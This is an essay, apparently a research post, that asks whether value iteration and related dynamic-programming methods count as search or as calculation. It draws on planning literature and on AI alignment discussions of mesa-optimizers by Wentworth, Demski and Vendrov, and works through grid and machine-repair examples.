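Value iteration looks at almost no candidate solutions, but that doesn't rule it out as search, because A* doesn't look at most of its candidates either. Nau, Kumar and Kanal (1982), in *A General Paradigm for A.I. Search Procedures*, describe search as starting with the set of all possible solutions, splitting it into smaller sets and pruning some of them. A program may prune a set as long as at least one of the remaining sets contains an optimal solution. In A*, each partial path stands for the set of all its extensions to a goal. When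 two partial paths end at the same node, A* drops the costlier one along with all its extensions, without having generated any of those extensions.

A Bellman update does this in reverse, comparing different endings that start from the same place, whereas A* compares different beginnings that lead to the same place. Nau and colleagues don't discuss dynamic programming in that paper, but their condition for pruning fits the maximum in Bellman's formula. However, A* stores partial paths, while a value map holds only numbers, so a program has to reconstruct the route from them afterwards.

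### How planning researchers use the word

Planning researchers have often used "search" broadly enough to include dynamic programming. In the classic textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines planning as any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a policy. According to the chapter, researchers view planning over states mainly as "a search through the state space for an optimal policy" or for a path to a goal, and its first example of such planning is dynamic programming. The chapter describes other state-space methods as differing from dynamic programming's sweeps only in the kind of update, the order of the updates, and how long the program keeps the results.

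Keller and Helmert use the word "search" the same way. They describe asynchronous versions of value iteration as ones that "do not search the state space exhaustively", which implies that ordinary value iteration does.

Sutton and Barto also describe plan-space planning, a search through plans in which operators turn one plan into another, as in evolutionary methods. This matters for Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, in which the search space consists of things like outputs, policies, plans or strategies. Value iteration steps through states to find a policy, so one can follow the textbook in calling it search and still doubt that it searches the kind of space Hubinger and colleagues meant.

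The use of the word "search" also varies. LaValle covers search methods and value iteration in different parts of the same chapter. The section *A Unified View of the Search Methods* gives a common template in which every method gradually builds a search graph, the part of the state space it has explored so far. A full sweep of Bellman updates builds no such graph, because it starts with all the states in memory.

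### Frameworks that put value iteration and tree search in one family

Researchers have been trying to work out how dynamic programming relates to search since at least the early 1980s. *New insights into the relationships among branch and bound, dynamic programming*, a conference summary, describes "great confusion" in the literature about what dynamic programming is and how it relates to the search procedures of artificial intelligence. To resolve this, it proposes the composite decision process, a general model of discrete optimization problems. *The Composite Decision Process* (Kumar and Kanal, 1983) presents this model as a unifying formulation of search procedures, including dynamic programming. *Domain-Independent Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes that Kumar and Kanal's formalism uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building wholes out of parts.

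Kumar (1984), in *A General Bottom-up Procedure for Searching And/Or Graphs*, goes further and treats dynamic programming procedures as special cases of a search procedure. An AND/OR graph has OR nodes, where the planner picks one branch, such as an action, and AND nodes, where it must handle every branch, such as the possible outcomes of that action. Choosing one action at each OR node and covering all outcomes at each AND node gives a contingent policy. The journal article *A general heuristic bottom-up procedure for searching and/or graphs* extends the claim to graphs with loops, such as the graph of the nine-cell grid.

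Bonet and Geffner (2003), in *Faster Heuristic Search Algorithms for Planning with Uncertainty and Full Feedback*, treat heuristic search as a form of value iteration. Their FIND-and-REVISE procedure begins with optimistic estimates of the remaining cost. It looks for a state that is reachable by following the current values and whose value differs from the one computed from its successors by more than a small threshold. It updates that state's value and repeats until no such state is left. Bonet and Geffner prove that as the threshold shrinks to zero, the values approach the optimal ones for all the states an optimal policy visits. They present the procedure as the idea behind several existing algorithms, including LAO*, a relative of A* that handles chance and loops. When introducing an algorithm called Learning in Depth-First Search, Geffner similarly says that dynamic programming offers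 a unified framework but can't handle large spaces, while heuristic search can handle them but lacks a common foundation.

In FIND-and-REVISE, however, "search" refers to the FIND step, and ordinary value iteration has no such step because it updates every state. A defender can answer that this makes value iteration an exhaustive search, which is still search. Bonet and Geffner's experiments suggest that the difference is mainly in running time. On a simulated racetrack with 353,991 states, of which an optimal policy visits about 10%, value iteration took 102 seconds without a heuristic, while HDP, a version of FIND-and-REVISE that looks for states depth-first, took 158. With a good heuristic, value iteration took 91 seconds and HDP took 31, plus about 86 seconds to compute the heuristic.

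Keller and Helmert's framework, trial-based heuristic tree search, defines an algorithm by five choices: the heuristic, the rule for updating values, how to select actions, how to select outcomes, and how long each trial runs. The framework covers dynamic programming, Monte Carlo tree search and heuristic search. Keller and Helmert note that value iteration fits the framework, but they leave it out of their study because it would have to select every action at every step, and they wanted algorithms that give a reasonable answer quickly and improve with time.

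The broadest of these frameworks comes from Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, who write of "planning (also known as search)". In their scheme every algorithm repeatedly picks a state to improve, looks ahead from it, and uses the result to update its estimates. Their comparison includes the following choices:

| | Value iteration | LAO* | Monte Carlo tree search |
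|---|---|---|---|
| State to improve next | Every state, in a fixed order | States reached from the start | States reached from the start |
| Depth of each look ahead | One move | One or more moves | To the end of the task |
| Actions tried | All, in order | The best so far, then all actions at the edge of the explored part | Those with high or uncertain value |
| Estimate used where it stops | Value from earlier updates | Heuristic | None |
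| Combining the results | Maximum over actions, weighted average over outcomes | Maximum over actions, weighted average over outcomes | Average of sampled results |

On this view, a Bellman update is a tree search one move deep, with stored values at the leaves. LAO* combines results more like value iteration than like Monte Carlo tree search, which nearly everyone counts as search.

Still, belonging to the same family as A* doesn't make an algorithm search, because the family is very wide. Moerland and colleagues also include Q-learning, which learns values from experience without a model and which few people would call search. They leave out evolutionary algorithms, which test whole policies and keep the better ones, because these don't use the structure of a Markov decision process. The frameworks show that the mechanics of value iteration and tree search don't differ sharply, but they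 can't establish which algorithms should be called search.

### Does it matter how long the values last?

Moerland and colleagues define planning as using a model and storing only a local solution, which is temporary and covers a subset of the states. An algorithm that stores a global solution, which is permanent and covers all states, counts as reinforcement learning. Value iteration uses a model but stores a global solution, so they call it a borderline case and class it as model-based reinforcement learning. However, they also introduce dynamic programming as a classic approach to planning and color-code value iteration as a planning algorithm in their comparison.

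A VIN tests this criterion because it seems global in one respect and local in the other. It computes a value for every cell on the map, but discards these values when the next map arrives. Whether its coverage is global depends on what "all states" means. If the states are the cells of a single map, the VIN covers all of them. But a trained VIN has to deal with many maps, so a full description of its situation includes the walls and the goal as well as the agent's position. The cells of one map are then a tiny subset of all the states, and the value map is local in both respects. With its kernels serving as a rough model, the planning part of a VIN would then count as planning, and so as search in Moerland and colleagues' terms.

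The network's weights are permanent, and they define a policy for every map the network might receive. The whole network is therefore a global solution with a local one inside it. Similarly, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero has a permanent network and builds a temporary search tree for each position.

The same test also shows that the criterion depends little on the sweeps themselves. By that criterion, a program that runs six sweeps on the nine-cell grid and saves the value map permanently is doing reinforcement learning. If it deletes the map after one trip, it no longer has a permanent solution, even though all 144 evaluations were the same. Moerland and colleagues wanted to separate two research fields, and asking what an algorithm keeps makes sense for that purpose, but it is not a reason to deny that value iteration searches.

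### Search as goal in, plan out

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines search by its inputs and outputs rather than by its mechanism. A general-purpose search process takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. An observer checks whether the process has done its job by evaluating consequences, but the process itself may or may not evaluate them.

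Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the essay after a discussion in which people meant very different things by "search". Several of them pictured "babble and prune", which means generating candidate solutions and throwing out the bad ones. Wentworth argues that this is only one search method, and usually an inefficient one. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a gap in their calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and then chooses a store near wherever they will be. They don't list whole trips and score them. Likewise, A* finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by solving smaller problems, such as how to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento, rather than by comparing complete routes.

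Value iteration fits this description well. Each cell's value is the answer to a smaller problem, and Wentworth lists storing the answers to common subproblems among the tricks of general-purpose search. In the comments, Leon Lang asked whether solving the subproblems still involves babbling. Wentworth replied that babbling is fine once a subproblem is small, and that most of the work is in breaking down the big problem. A Bellman update on the grid is a small subproblem, with four moves to try.

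Another commenter, Alex Turner, suggested calling all this "general-purpose planning", because "search" brings to mind algorithms such as A* and Monte Carlo tree search. Wentworth wanted readers to think of those algorithms, because they also don't work by generating whole plans and then discarding the bad ones.

Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition is too broad. It seems to include inverting a matrix to find a least-squares fit, the line or surface that minimizes the sum of the squared distances to a set of data points. This method takes a problem and returns an optimal answer, but Sourbut would call it a powerful heuristic, not search. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard way of solving linear equations, raises the same difficulty. Taken to its extreme, the objection is that the definition would count any problem-solving method as search.

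Wentworth's answer has to rely on the phrase "from a fairly broad range", which Sourbut allowed might exclude the example. A least-squares routine accepts any data but solves only one kind of problem. Wentworth writes that a general-purpose process needn't solve every problem, which would be computationally hopeless, but must handle a broad range of them, ideally in a realistic environment. This requirement excludes the most specialized routines but leaves open how broad the range must be.

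Sourbut preferred to reserve "search" for algorithms that evaluate or otherwise weigh proposals. Value iteration fits this narrower definition because at every cell the program evaluates each available move and keeps the value of the best, a step that matrix inversion lacks. The proposals it weighs are single moves rather than whole plans.

Value iteration is a general algorithm, since it accepts any finite Markov decision process, but a trained VIN is much narrower. It is retargetable in that moving the single 1 in its goal image sends the agent somewhere else, even on maps it has never seen. Wentworth's example of retargetability is a path-finding algorithm that accepts any start and end point in a graph, and a VIN comes close to that on grids like those it trained on. But the grid networks' input can't express goals like "visit both of these cells in order" or "arrive as late as possible".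 Wentworth's essay opens with a list of one person's jobs, which included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and dealing with neighbors' complaints at a party. If general-purpose search must handle tasks that varied, a VIN isn't close. By Wentworth's definition, a VIN reasonably counts as performing a narrow kind of search, but not general-purpose search.

Wentworth's definition also covers networks that nobody designed to plan. On 8×8 grids, the ordinary convolutional network that Tamar and colleagues tested did almost as well as the VIN. If the VIN's performance on those maps makes it a searcher, the convolutional network seems to be one too, even though it has no repeated update. Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends instead on which algorithm a network runs. On larger maps, the convolutional network failed much more often than the VIN. Under Wentworth's definition,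 we can account for that difference once it appears in the results, but to predict it we have to look at how each network computes its moves.

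## The case that they are calculation and not search

Tree search and six sweeps of value iteration return the same number for A1, but only tree search builds routes to get it. If "search" names a method rather than a kind of result, this difference is a reason to class the sweeps with long division and matrix inversion. How strong a reason it is depends on what a method must include to count as search. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019) lists some features to check for.

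### What selection requires

Demski wrote the essay in response to Hubinger and colleagues, and it divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process tries explicit candidates and keeps the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one run through the world, so every decision along the way counts. Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, in which a program constructs a possible solution, such as a set of weights for a neural network, measures how good it is, and tries again. In a process of this kind:

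- the process can construct any candidate in the search space
- it gets direct feedback on the quality of each one
- a candidate's quality doesn't depend on what the process chose earlier
- only the final output matters.

Demski offers these as features of a loose cluster rather than a formal definition, and doesn't discuss value iteration.

If the candidates are routes or policies, value iteration doesn't construct them. On the nine-cell grid, the program stores six changing numbers. Anyone could read a policy off the value map after any sweep, but the program does so only at the end, and it has no way to test a different policy. Demski allows for selection processes that run out of time before trying every candidate, but value iteration doesn't try even one whole policy.

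The program doesn't get feedback on whole policies either, because the values in each map are often not those of any policy. In the version of the grid where moving up from C2 works eight times in ten, the first two sweeps gave C2 the values 0.8 and 0.944. Neither is the value of a policy, since a policy that moves up from C2 earns about 0.9756 from there and every other policy earns 0. They are the values of plans that stop after one or two moves, as the unrolled formula showed, but only because the program started from zero. If it starts every open cell at 2, the first sweep gives C2 a value of 1.8 for bumping into a wall, nearly twice the most the robot could earn, though the sweeps still converge to the right answer.

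The lack of direct feedback is weaker evidence against search than the lack of candidates, because Demski makes an exception for games and puts chess programs firmly on the side of selection. Finding the true quality of a chess move would take far too much computation, so these programs estimate it by recursively looking for good moves in the positions that follow. A Bellman update also scores a move by an estimate of what follows, but it reads that estimate from memory instead of generating the later moves. Chess programs also read some estimates from memory, since they keep tables of positions they have already scored.

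Value iteration has the other features on the list. The length of a route doesn't depend on what the program computed in the last sweep, and nobody acts on the intermediate value maps. Demski used these features to separate selection from control. Any calculation that finishes before someone acts on it has them, including long division, so they don't show that value iteration is search.

The essay's closest example to value iteration is a guided missile that has a model of the world and an explicit objective, and uses "explicit formulae rather than any search" to work out how to reach that objective. Demski, who wasn't sure how real missiles work, says that such a missile would not be a selection process and would lack a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Value iteration also has a model, an objective and a formula, but the program must apply the formula many times. The comparison holds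 only if the formula doesn't itself contain a search.

### Solving for the values of one policy

In a simple example, a machine is either working or broken. A working machine earns 8 each turn and has an even chance of being broken on the next. When it is broken, the owner can wait for free, with an even chance that it works next turn, or pay 1 for a repair that always succeeds. The discount factor γ is 0.5, which makes the values converge quickly. The owner has a choice only when the machine is broken, so there are only two policies.

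Suppose the owner always pays. The values of the two states, V_w for working and V_b for broken, then satisfy

V_w = 8 + 0.5 (0.5 V_w + 0.5 V_b)

V_b = −1 + 0.5 V_w

Putting the second equation into the first gives 0.625 V_w = 7.75, so V_w is 12.4 and V_b is 5.2. The same method gives the values 12 and 4 for an owner who always waits. For any number of states, the general form is the system of linear equations (I − γP)V = r, where P holds the transition probabilities under the policy, r holds the rewards, and I is the identity matrix. Gauss–Jordan elimination does the same kind of substitution for larger systems. It involves no candidates, because the policy already fixes every choice.

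When there are many states, a program can avoid elimination by starting with zeros and repeating V_{k+1} = r + γPV_k. This is a Bellman sweep without the maximum. Value iteration adds the maximum over waiting and paying. The table shows the values of the working and the broken state under both procedures:

| Sweep | Always pay, no maximum | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 8, −1 | 8, 0 |
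| 2 | 9.75, 3 | 10, 3 |
| 3 | 11.1875, 3.875 | 11.25, 4 |
| 4 | 11.765625, 4.59375 | 11.8125, 4.625 |
| Limit | 12.4, 5.2 | 12.4, 5.2 |

Few people would describe the middle column as search, since it evaluates a policy that someone has already chosen. The right-hand column comes from nearly the same arithmetic. In the first sweep, waiting has the higher value, 0 against −1 for paying. In the second, paying has the higher value, 3 against 2 for waiting, and it stays higher in every later sweep. From the second sweep on, the two procedures apply the same equations to slightly different numbers.

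The pair 12 and 4, which belongs to the policy of always waiting, never appears in the right-hand column. A selection process would solve both systems of equations and keep the better policy. Value iteration arrives at paying without computing the value of always waiting, which is good evidence that a program can find the best policy without comparing policies.

The two procedures also converge for the same reason, which is that a discount factor of 0.5 guarantees that each sweep at least halves the largest error. An update with this property is called a contraction, and taking the maximum preserves the property. In value iteration, the largest error falls from 12.4 to 5.2, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.5875. One can even fix the number of sweeps in advance. The optimal values must lie between 0 and 16 (a reward of 8 every turn, discounted by half each time, adds up to 16), so eleven sweeps bring every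 value to within 0.01 of the right answer.

Still, a contraction can be search. On a simple bowl-shaped function, gradient descent with a suitable step size also shrinks its error by a fixed factor at every step, and Demski counts gradient descent as selection. But in the comments on *Optimisation*, a 2026 essay about a similar distinction, one reader objects that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and never accepts or rejects anything. Another replies that it in effect selects among the possible small steps. However, gradient descent always has one complete candidate, a full set of weights that someone could test.

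Value iteration improves the accuracy of a set of numbers, the value map. A defender of the search view could call the map a candidate solution and say that the amount by which a sweep changes it measures how far off it is. But the map is a candidate solution to an equation, so the same description would make every iterative method for solving equations count as search.

### Using the maximum as a kind of addition

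The Bellman equation for a problem with deterministic outcomes and no discount is linear in an arithmetic that uses the maximum as its addition and ordinary addition as its multiplication. In ordinary arithmetic, the maximum makes the equation nonlinear, which seems to separate it from the systems that elimination can solve. The alternative arithmetic is a semiring, a number system with an addition and a multiplication that obey the distributive law but need not allow subtraction. *Universal algorithms for solving the matrix Bellman equations over semirings* (Litvinov, Rodionov and colleagues, 2012) surveys algorithms that work in any semiring, including one that uses the minimum in place of the maximum, which suits shortest routes.

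Familiar methods for solving linear equations then become planning algorithms. Litvinov and colleagues credit B. A. Carré with showing that Bellman's shortest-path method corresponds to a version of Jacobi's method, and Ford's algorithm to a version of the Gauss–Seidel method. Jacobi's method updates all the unknowns from their old values, while Gauss–Seidel uses each new value as soon as it is computed. Gauss–Jordan elimination becomes a general form of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a graph.

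Elimination also works on the nine-cell grid. Let d be a cell's distance from the goal in moves. From A1 the only useful move is down, so d(A1) = 1 + d(A2). From A2 the robot can go up or down, so

d(A2) = min[1 + d(A1), 1 + d(A3)] = min[2 + d(A2), 1 + d(A3)]

A finite distance can't equal itself plus 2, so d(A2) = 1 + d(A3). The same substitution along the corridor gives d(C2) = 1, and working back gives the other distances. This calculation solves six equations with six unknowns and uses no sweeps or routes.

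This bears directly on the main argument for calling the sweeps search, which was that unrolling them gives a maximum over every possible sequence of moves. Sweeps for a fixed policy unroll in the same way. In ordinary arithmetic, the solution of (I − γP)V = r is

V = (I + γP + γ²P² + …) r

and each power of P adds up the probabilities of all paths of a certain length. If the owner of the machine always waits, twenty moves can produce 2^20 different histories, over a million, and the sweeps take a correctly weighted average over all of them. Computing an average isn't search. So the fact that a calculation implicitly covers an enormous number of paths can't by itself make it search.

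The distributive law saves the work in both cases. A program can compute (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) as 3 × 7, or it can multiply everything out and add 3, 4, 6 and 8. Both methods give 21, but only the second computes the four products. Rewriting max(a + b, a + c) as a + max(b, c) is the same step, with maximum in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication. A closed formula is a more extreme case. Someone who computes the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 4,096 as 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 gets 8,390,656 without adding 4,096 numbers.

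A method can therefore return the same answer as an enumeration without being one. This is a sound reply to anyone who infers that value iteration is search because its results match those of tree search. It has less force against Wentworth, who never thought that search requires enumeration. The closed formula is also a slightly unfair parallel, because it doesn't use the individual numbers, while every sweep evaluates every move available in every state. The factored product is a closer parallel because it still uses all four original numbers.

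The algebra also has a limit. When actions have uncertain outcomes, as the machine's do, the update combines maxima with weighted averages, so the equation isn't linear in ordinary arithmetic or in the arithmetic that uses the maximum as addition.

### The dispute over Gauss–Jordan elimination

Wentworth and Ivan Vendrov discussed whether solving equations can count as search. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) argues that training is unlikely to produce networks that search internally, because search uses computation and memory that the network could use for a better policy. Vendrov defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and considers it more search-like the more candidates it evaluates.

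In the comments, Wentworth proposed the broader definition of search as a process that takes in a goal and outputs a plan. Vendrov responded by ranking examples by how many candidates they evaluate. A* and gradient descent typically evaluate millions on realistic problems. People solving a problem may evaluate a few dozen, which Vendrov calls "not very search-like". Gauss–Jordan elimination evaluates none and computes the optimal solution directly, and Vendrov writes that calling it a search algorithm "seems quite strange". Vendrov added that Wentworth's definition fits every optimization process, including Gauss–Jordan elimination.

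Wentworth replied that search and a narrow notion of optimization are indeed roughly synonymous, since both take an objective and return something that scores highly on it. Wentworth added that this narrow notion is the one that matters for arguments about mesa-optimizers. When another commenter complained that the definition covered lookup tables, Wentworth said that it excludes methods that work on only a small number of problems, which might exclude Gauss–Jordan elimination, though Wentworth didn't say so.

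The survey of semiring algorithms makes the example awkward for both of them. If elimination is too specialized to be search, one has to explain why the same program, with the minimum in place of addition, finds the shortest route between any two points in a graph. That is very close to Wentworth's own example of a process that someone can point at different goals. And if elimination evaluates no possibilities, one has to look at the central step of the program, which Litvinov and colleagues write as

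a(k,j) = a(k,j) ⊕ a(k,i) ⊙ a(i,j)

where ⊕ and ⊙ are the semiring's addition and multiplication. In ordinary arithmetic this adds a product to a number. In the arithmetic of shortest routes it compares the best distance found so far from k to j with the distance by way of i, and keeps the shorter. Vendrov is plainly right about matrix inversion. For route-finding the same line of code does weigh two alternatives, although it stores only their lengths.

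On Vendrov's ranking, exact value iteration belongs next to Gauss–Jordan elimination if the candidates are whole plans, because it evaluates none of them. If single moves count as candidates, it evaluated 144 on the nine-cell grid. Later in the comments, Vendrov loosened the definition to include processes that behave as if they were iterating over solutions, especially on inputs unlike those they trained on. Value iteration behaves that way on every map, but so does elimination on every system it can solve. Elimination would then count as search too, so it could no longer support the view that value iteration is calculation.

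Vendrov makes an exception for domains such as randomized mazes, where training might favour search because there are few regularities for a network to exploit. Value iteration networks and gated path planning networks train on this kind of map. But if Bellman sweeps are calculation, the exception isn't needed even there, since a network could learn to solve random mazes by sweeps, without search.

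### What the maximum adds

In ordinary equation solving, the weighing happens when someone chooses a method, as Oliver Sourbut's least squares example shows. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Sourbut describes someone who notices the relevant features of a problem, recalls matrix inversion, judges that it will work, and then runs it. The proposal being weighed is the method itself. The person might reject it, for example because the problem has too many dimensions, but that decision comes before the inversion starts, and the inversion itself involves no weighing of proposals. This is why Sourbut calls it a powerful heuristic, meaning here a ready-made method that leads straight to an answer, not an estimate of remaining cost or a learned rule for choosing actions.

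Computing the values of a fixed policy fits that description completely. Value iteration doesn't, since it weighs single moves in every sweep. Sourbut doesn't require this weighing to use a full model of the consequences, so rough early estimates are enough. Demski's list gives a similar result if the candidates are single moves, because the program can construct every move available in a state and scores each one.

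Bertsekas's lecture *Abstract Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the relation between the two cases geometrically. For a fixed policy, the update is a linear operation on the values. The optimal update is the "lower envelope" of all these linear operations, meaning that it takes the lowest result any of them gives (Bertsekas minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards). For the broken machine, the two operations are 0.25 V_w + 0.25 V_b for waiting and −1 + 0.5 V_w for paying, and value iteration takes the higher result.

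On the nine-cell grid there are 4,096 policies, each with its own linear system. Elimination in ordinary arithmetic can solve any one of these systems, but the maximum selects which one to solve. In the machine example, it took only two comparisons to reach the right choice, and everything after the second sweep refined the values without changing the policy. The program continued making comparisons because it had no test for whether the policy was final.

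A defender of the calculation view can answer that taking the larger of two numbers is a very small operation to call search. A calculator does the same when it computes the absolute value of x, which is the larger of x and −x, and it would be odd to say that the calculator is searching. This is a fair point, but the numbers in a Bellman update represent what different actions would lead to, according to an objective that the program stores. Choosing between actions on that basis is much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind than computing an absolute value is. The calculation view is strong for whole plans, because value iteration doesn't try them out, but considerably weaker for single moves, because it does try those.

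In some problems even the comparison of single moves disappears. One of the examples in Bertsekas's lecture has a state x, which could be a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. A steering action u changes x to ax + bu and costs qx² + ru². If the current estimate of all later costs is Kx², the update is

F(K)x² = min_u [qx² + ru² + K(ax + bu)²]

There are infinitely many actions, so a program can't try them one by one. Instead, it can set the derivative to zero, which gives the best u directly, and the new K is q + a²rK/(r + b²K). With all four constants equal to 1, value iteration repeatedly replaces K with 1 + K/(1 + K), which gives 1, 1.5, 1.6 and about 1.615, approaching about 1.618. For this problem the sweeps are purely calculation, since they find the optimal policy for every x without scoring any actions. On the grid there is no such formula for the best move, so the program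 has to score all four.

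## The case that search and heuristics do not divide these algorithms

People who hold the search view and people who hold the calculation view agree that search is distinct from other ways of finding a plan, but disagree about whether value iteration is search. On the third view, there is no such distinction, or at least none that separates value iteration from closely related algorithms. The main evidence is that small changes turn value iteration into A*, which nearly everyone calls search, or into a method that evaluates complete policies one after another. It is hard to say which of these changes would make it search.

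### Changing the order of the updates

On the nine-cell grid, only one value changes in each sweep, so 30 of the 36 Bellman updates change nothing. A program can skip most of these. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) point out in *Acting, Planning, and Learning* that asynchronous value iteration can update states in any order and still converge to the optimal values, as long as it keeps updating every state.

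Prioritized sweeping takes advantage of this. The program tracks how much an update would change each state's value, and always updates the state whose value would change most. At the start, only C2's value would change. Once C2 is worth 1, an update would raise C3 by 0.9, and once C3 is worth 0.9, an update would raise B3 by 0.81, and so on back to A1. The program makes six updates instead of 36, plus some bookkeeping, and doesn't need to be given the right order in advance.

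Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, handles the same six cells in the same order if it starts at the goal and works backwards. *Discrete Planning* derives it from value iteration by identifying which states' costs can still change. Some states have an infinite cost because no path to them has been found yet, and others have a cost that is already final. The rest have a finite cost that may still fall, and Dijkstra's algorithm keeps these in a queue, lowest cost first. In a five-state example from the chapter, value iteration first gives one state a cost of 4, from a direct edge, and lowers it to 2 a sweep later, when it finds a lower-cost path through an intermediate state. Dijkstra's algorithm never uses the 4 to update other states, because it processes the intermediate state first.

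The chapter also gives a more general version in which the program can take states from the queue in any order. On a finite graph, the program still ends with an optimal plan if one exists, and a bad order only makes it repeat work.

A* keeps a similar queue but includes a heuristic estimate in the sorting. If the heuristic is zero everywhere, A* is Dijkstra's algorithm. Three changes therefore lead from value iteration to A*: skip the useless updates, start from the robot's position instead of the goal, and add the estimate to the sorting rule. Skipping useless updates hardly seems enough to turn a calculation into a search, and neither does reversing the direction, since value iteration works in both directions. That leaves the estimate, but if it makes the difference, Dijkstra's algorithm isn't search and would become search if someone replaced the zeros with numbers too small to affect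 the order. *Discrete Planning* lists Dijkstra's algorithm among its search methods and also calls it a special form of dynamic programming.

### Acting on an estimate until it is exact

The algorithms above finish computing before anyone moves. Korf, in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, a conference paper from 1988, describes a method called Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*) that alternates between computing and moving. Every state starts with a heuristic estimate of its cost to the goal. In the simplest version, the agent repeats three steps:

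1. For each neighbouring state, it adds the cost of moving there to that neighbour's estimate.
2. It stores the lowest total as the new estimate for the state it is in.
3. It moves to the neighbour that gave the lowest total.

The first two steps are a Bellman update, with costs and a minimum in place of rewards and a maximum.

On the nine-cell grid, where each move has a cost of 1, the initial estimates can be the distances to the goal with the walls ignored. They are then correct for four cells and too low for A1 and A2. If blocked moves are left out, the agent can only go from A1 to A2, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. It raises A1's estimate from 2 to 4 and moves down. At A2, going back up and going on to A3 both give 5, so the agent stores 5 and chooses between them at random. If it goes on to A3, it walks straight to the goal, and the remaining updates change nothing. On a second trip from A1,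 it uses A2's estimate of 5 to raise A1's to 6, which makes every estimate exact.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the first trip | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the second trip | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the agent goes back up at A2 instead, it raises A1 to 6 straight away and then turns round. The trip takes eight moves instead of six, but one trip is enough to make all the estimates exact.

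Korf proves that an agent can't walk in circles forever, even if it follows bad estimates, provided that there are finitely many states, every move has a positive cost, the estimates are finite and the agent can reach a goal from every state. The estimate that the agent stores in the state it leaves is always higher than the one in the state it enters, because it includes the cost of the move. Each trip round a loop therefore raises the lowest estimate on that loop, and the agent leaves once another route has a better estimate.

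Korf also proves that over repeated trips LRTA*'s estimates converge to the exact costs along every optimal path from a starting state to a goal. No initial estimate can be too high, since the agent might then never visit a state that looks worse than it is. The starting states and the choices between tied moves must also be random. The theorem does not cover states off the optimal paths, whose exact values an agent acting optimally would not need, and on a large open map many of these states could keep their rough initial estimates forever.

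Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995), in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming*, extended LRTA* to actions with uncertain outcomes. Like LRTA*, their algorithm, real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), updates the current state and then takes the action that looks best. In the slippery version of the grid, where moving up from C2 fails two times in ten, the true cost from C2 is 1.25 moves. Starting from an estimate of 1, successive visits to C2 give 1.2, 1.24 and 1.248. A robot that slips updates C2 again before its next attempt, so it corrects the estimate soonest when the estimate has just proved too low.

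RTDP can make its trips in simulation, before the robot moves. According to Ghallab and colleagues, it converges to the optimal values if the initial estimates are never too high and a goal is reachable from every state, but no fixed number of trips guarantees this. A later version marks states as solved once their values and those of the states after them have settled, and it does have a bound on the number of trips.

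RTDP is hard to classify because it draws on both search and dynamic programming. It generalizes an algorithm from the search literature, but Barto and colleagues relied on the theory of asynchronous dynamic programming for their proofs. In practice, RTDP differs from value iteration mainly in what the program stores. Helmert and Röger explain in their lecture slides on planning that asynchronous value iteration keeps a table of estimates for all states, while RTDP builds up a table of only the relevant states.

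LAO*, a relative of A* that handles chance and loops, performs Bellman updates inside its search. It repeatedly adds a state at the edge of the part it has explored, then runs something very like value iteration on that state and the states that lead to it under the current policy. One variant ends each round by running value iteration itself on the current solution.

Ghallab and colleagues work through a 17-state example with AO*, which handles problems without loops. AO* expands ten states and solves the problem with 31 Bellman updates, while full sweeps take 85. The updates are the same in both cases, and AO* saves work by choosing which states to update.

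### A value map as a perfect heuristic

LRTA* starts with a heuristic and ends with exact costs. At both points, the agent stores a number for each state that represents the remaining cost. A heuristic and a finished value map therefore differ only in how accurate these numbers are.

How much an agent needs to look ahead depends on how accurate these estimates are. With perfect estimates, it only needs to compare the neighbouring states at each step, which is how *Discrete Planning* recovers an optimal plan from a finished map. A* also tends to explore fewer states as its estimates improve. With exact estimates, it can follow an optimal path directly, though ties may lead it to explore other states.

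Korf treats looking ahead as a way of computing a better heuristic. Each extra move of depth makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. On the Eight Puzzle, a 3×3 sliding-tile puzzle, a program that looked ten moves ahead examined an average of 92 positions per move and found solutions averaging 42 moves, twice the optimal length. On the 4×4 version, the Fifteen Puzzle, it had to look 22 moves ahead and examine 2,622 positions per move to find solutions equally close to optimal. With a more accurate stored estimate, the program could have reached the same quality with less lookahead. In planning, then, heuristics and search serve the same purpose, and a programmer can often use more of one and less of the other.

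A finished value map also comes close to being a heuristic in the other sense, a rule for acting without planning. If a programmer stores the best move for each cell of the grid and deletes the values, the robot just looks up its move. Its behaviour doesn't show whether those moves came from value iteration, tree search or hand calculation.

This is a good reason not to classify a system by its final product, but a weaker reason to abandon the distinction, because we can still ask what computation happens after a new problem arrives. A stored table does no new computation when the walls of a maze move, but a value iteration network (VIN) runs all its rounds again on the new map, so its answer doesn't come from a stored table of moves for that maze.

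### From value iteration to explicit policies

The strongest point in the calculation view was that value iteration never tries out a whole policy, but its close relative, policy iteration, does. It starts with some policy and computes that policy's exact value in every state, for example by solving the linear equations. It then switches each state to the action that looks best according to those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Ghallab and colleagues show that each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state, and strictly better in at least one unless the last was already optimal. Since there are finitely many policies, the process must end.

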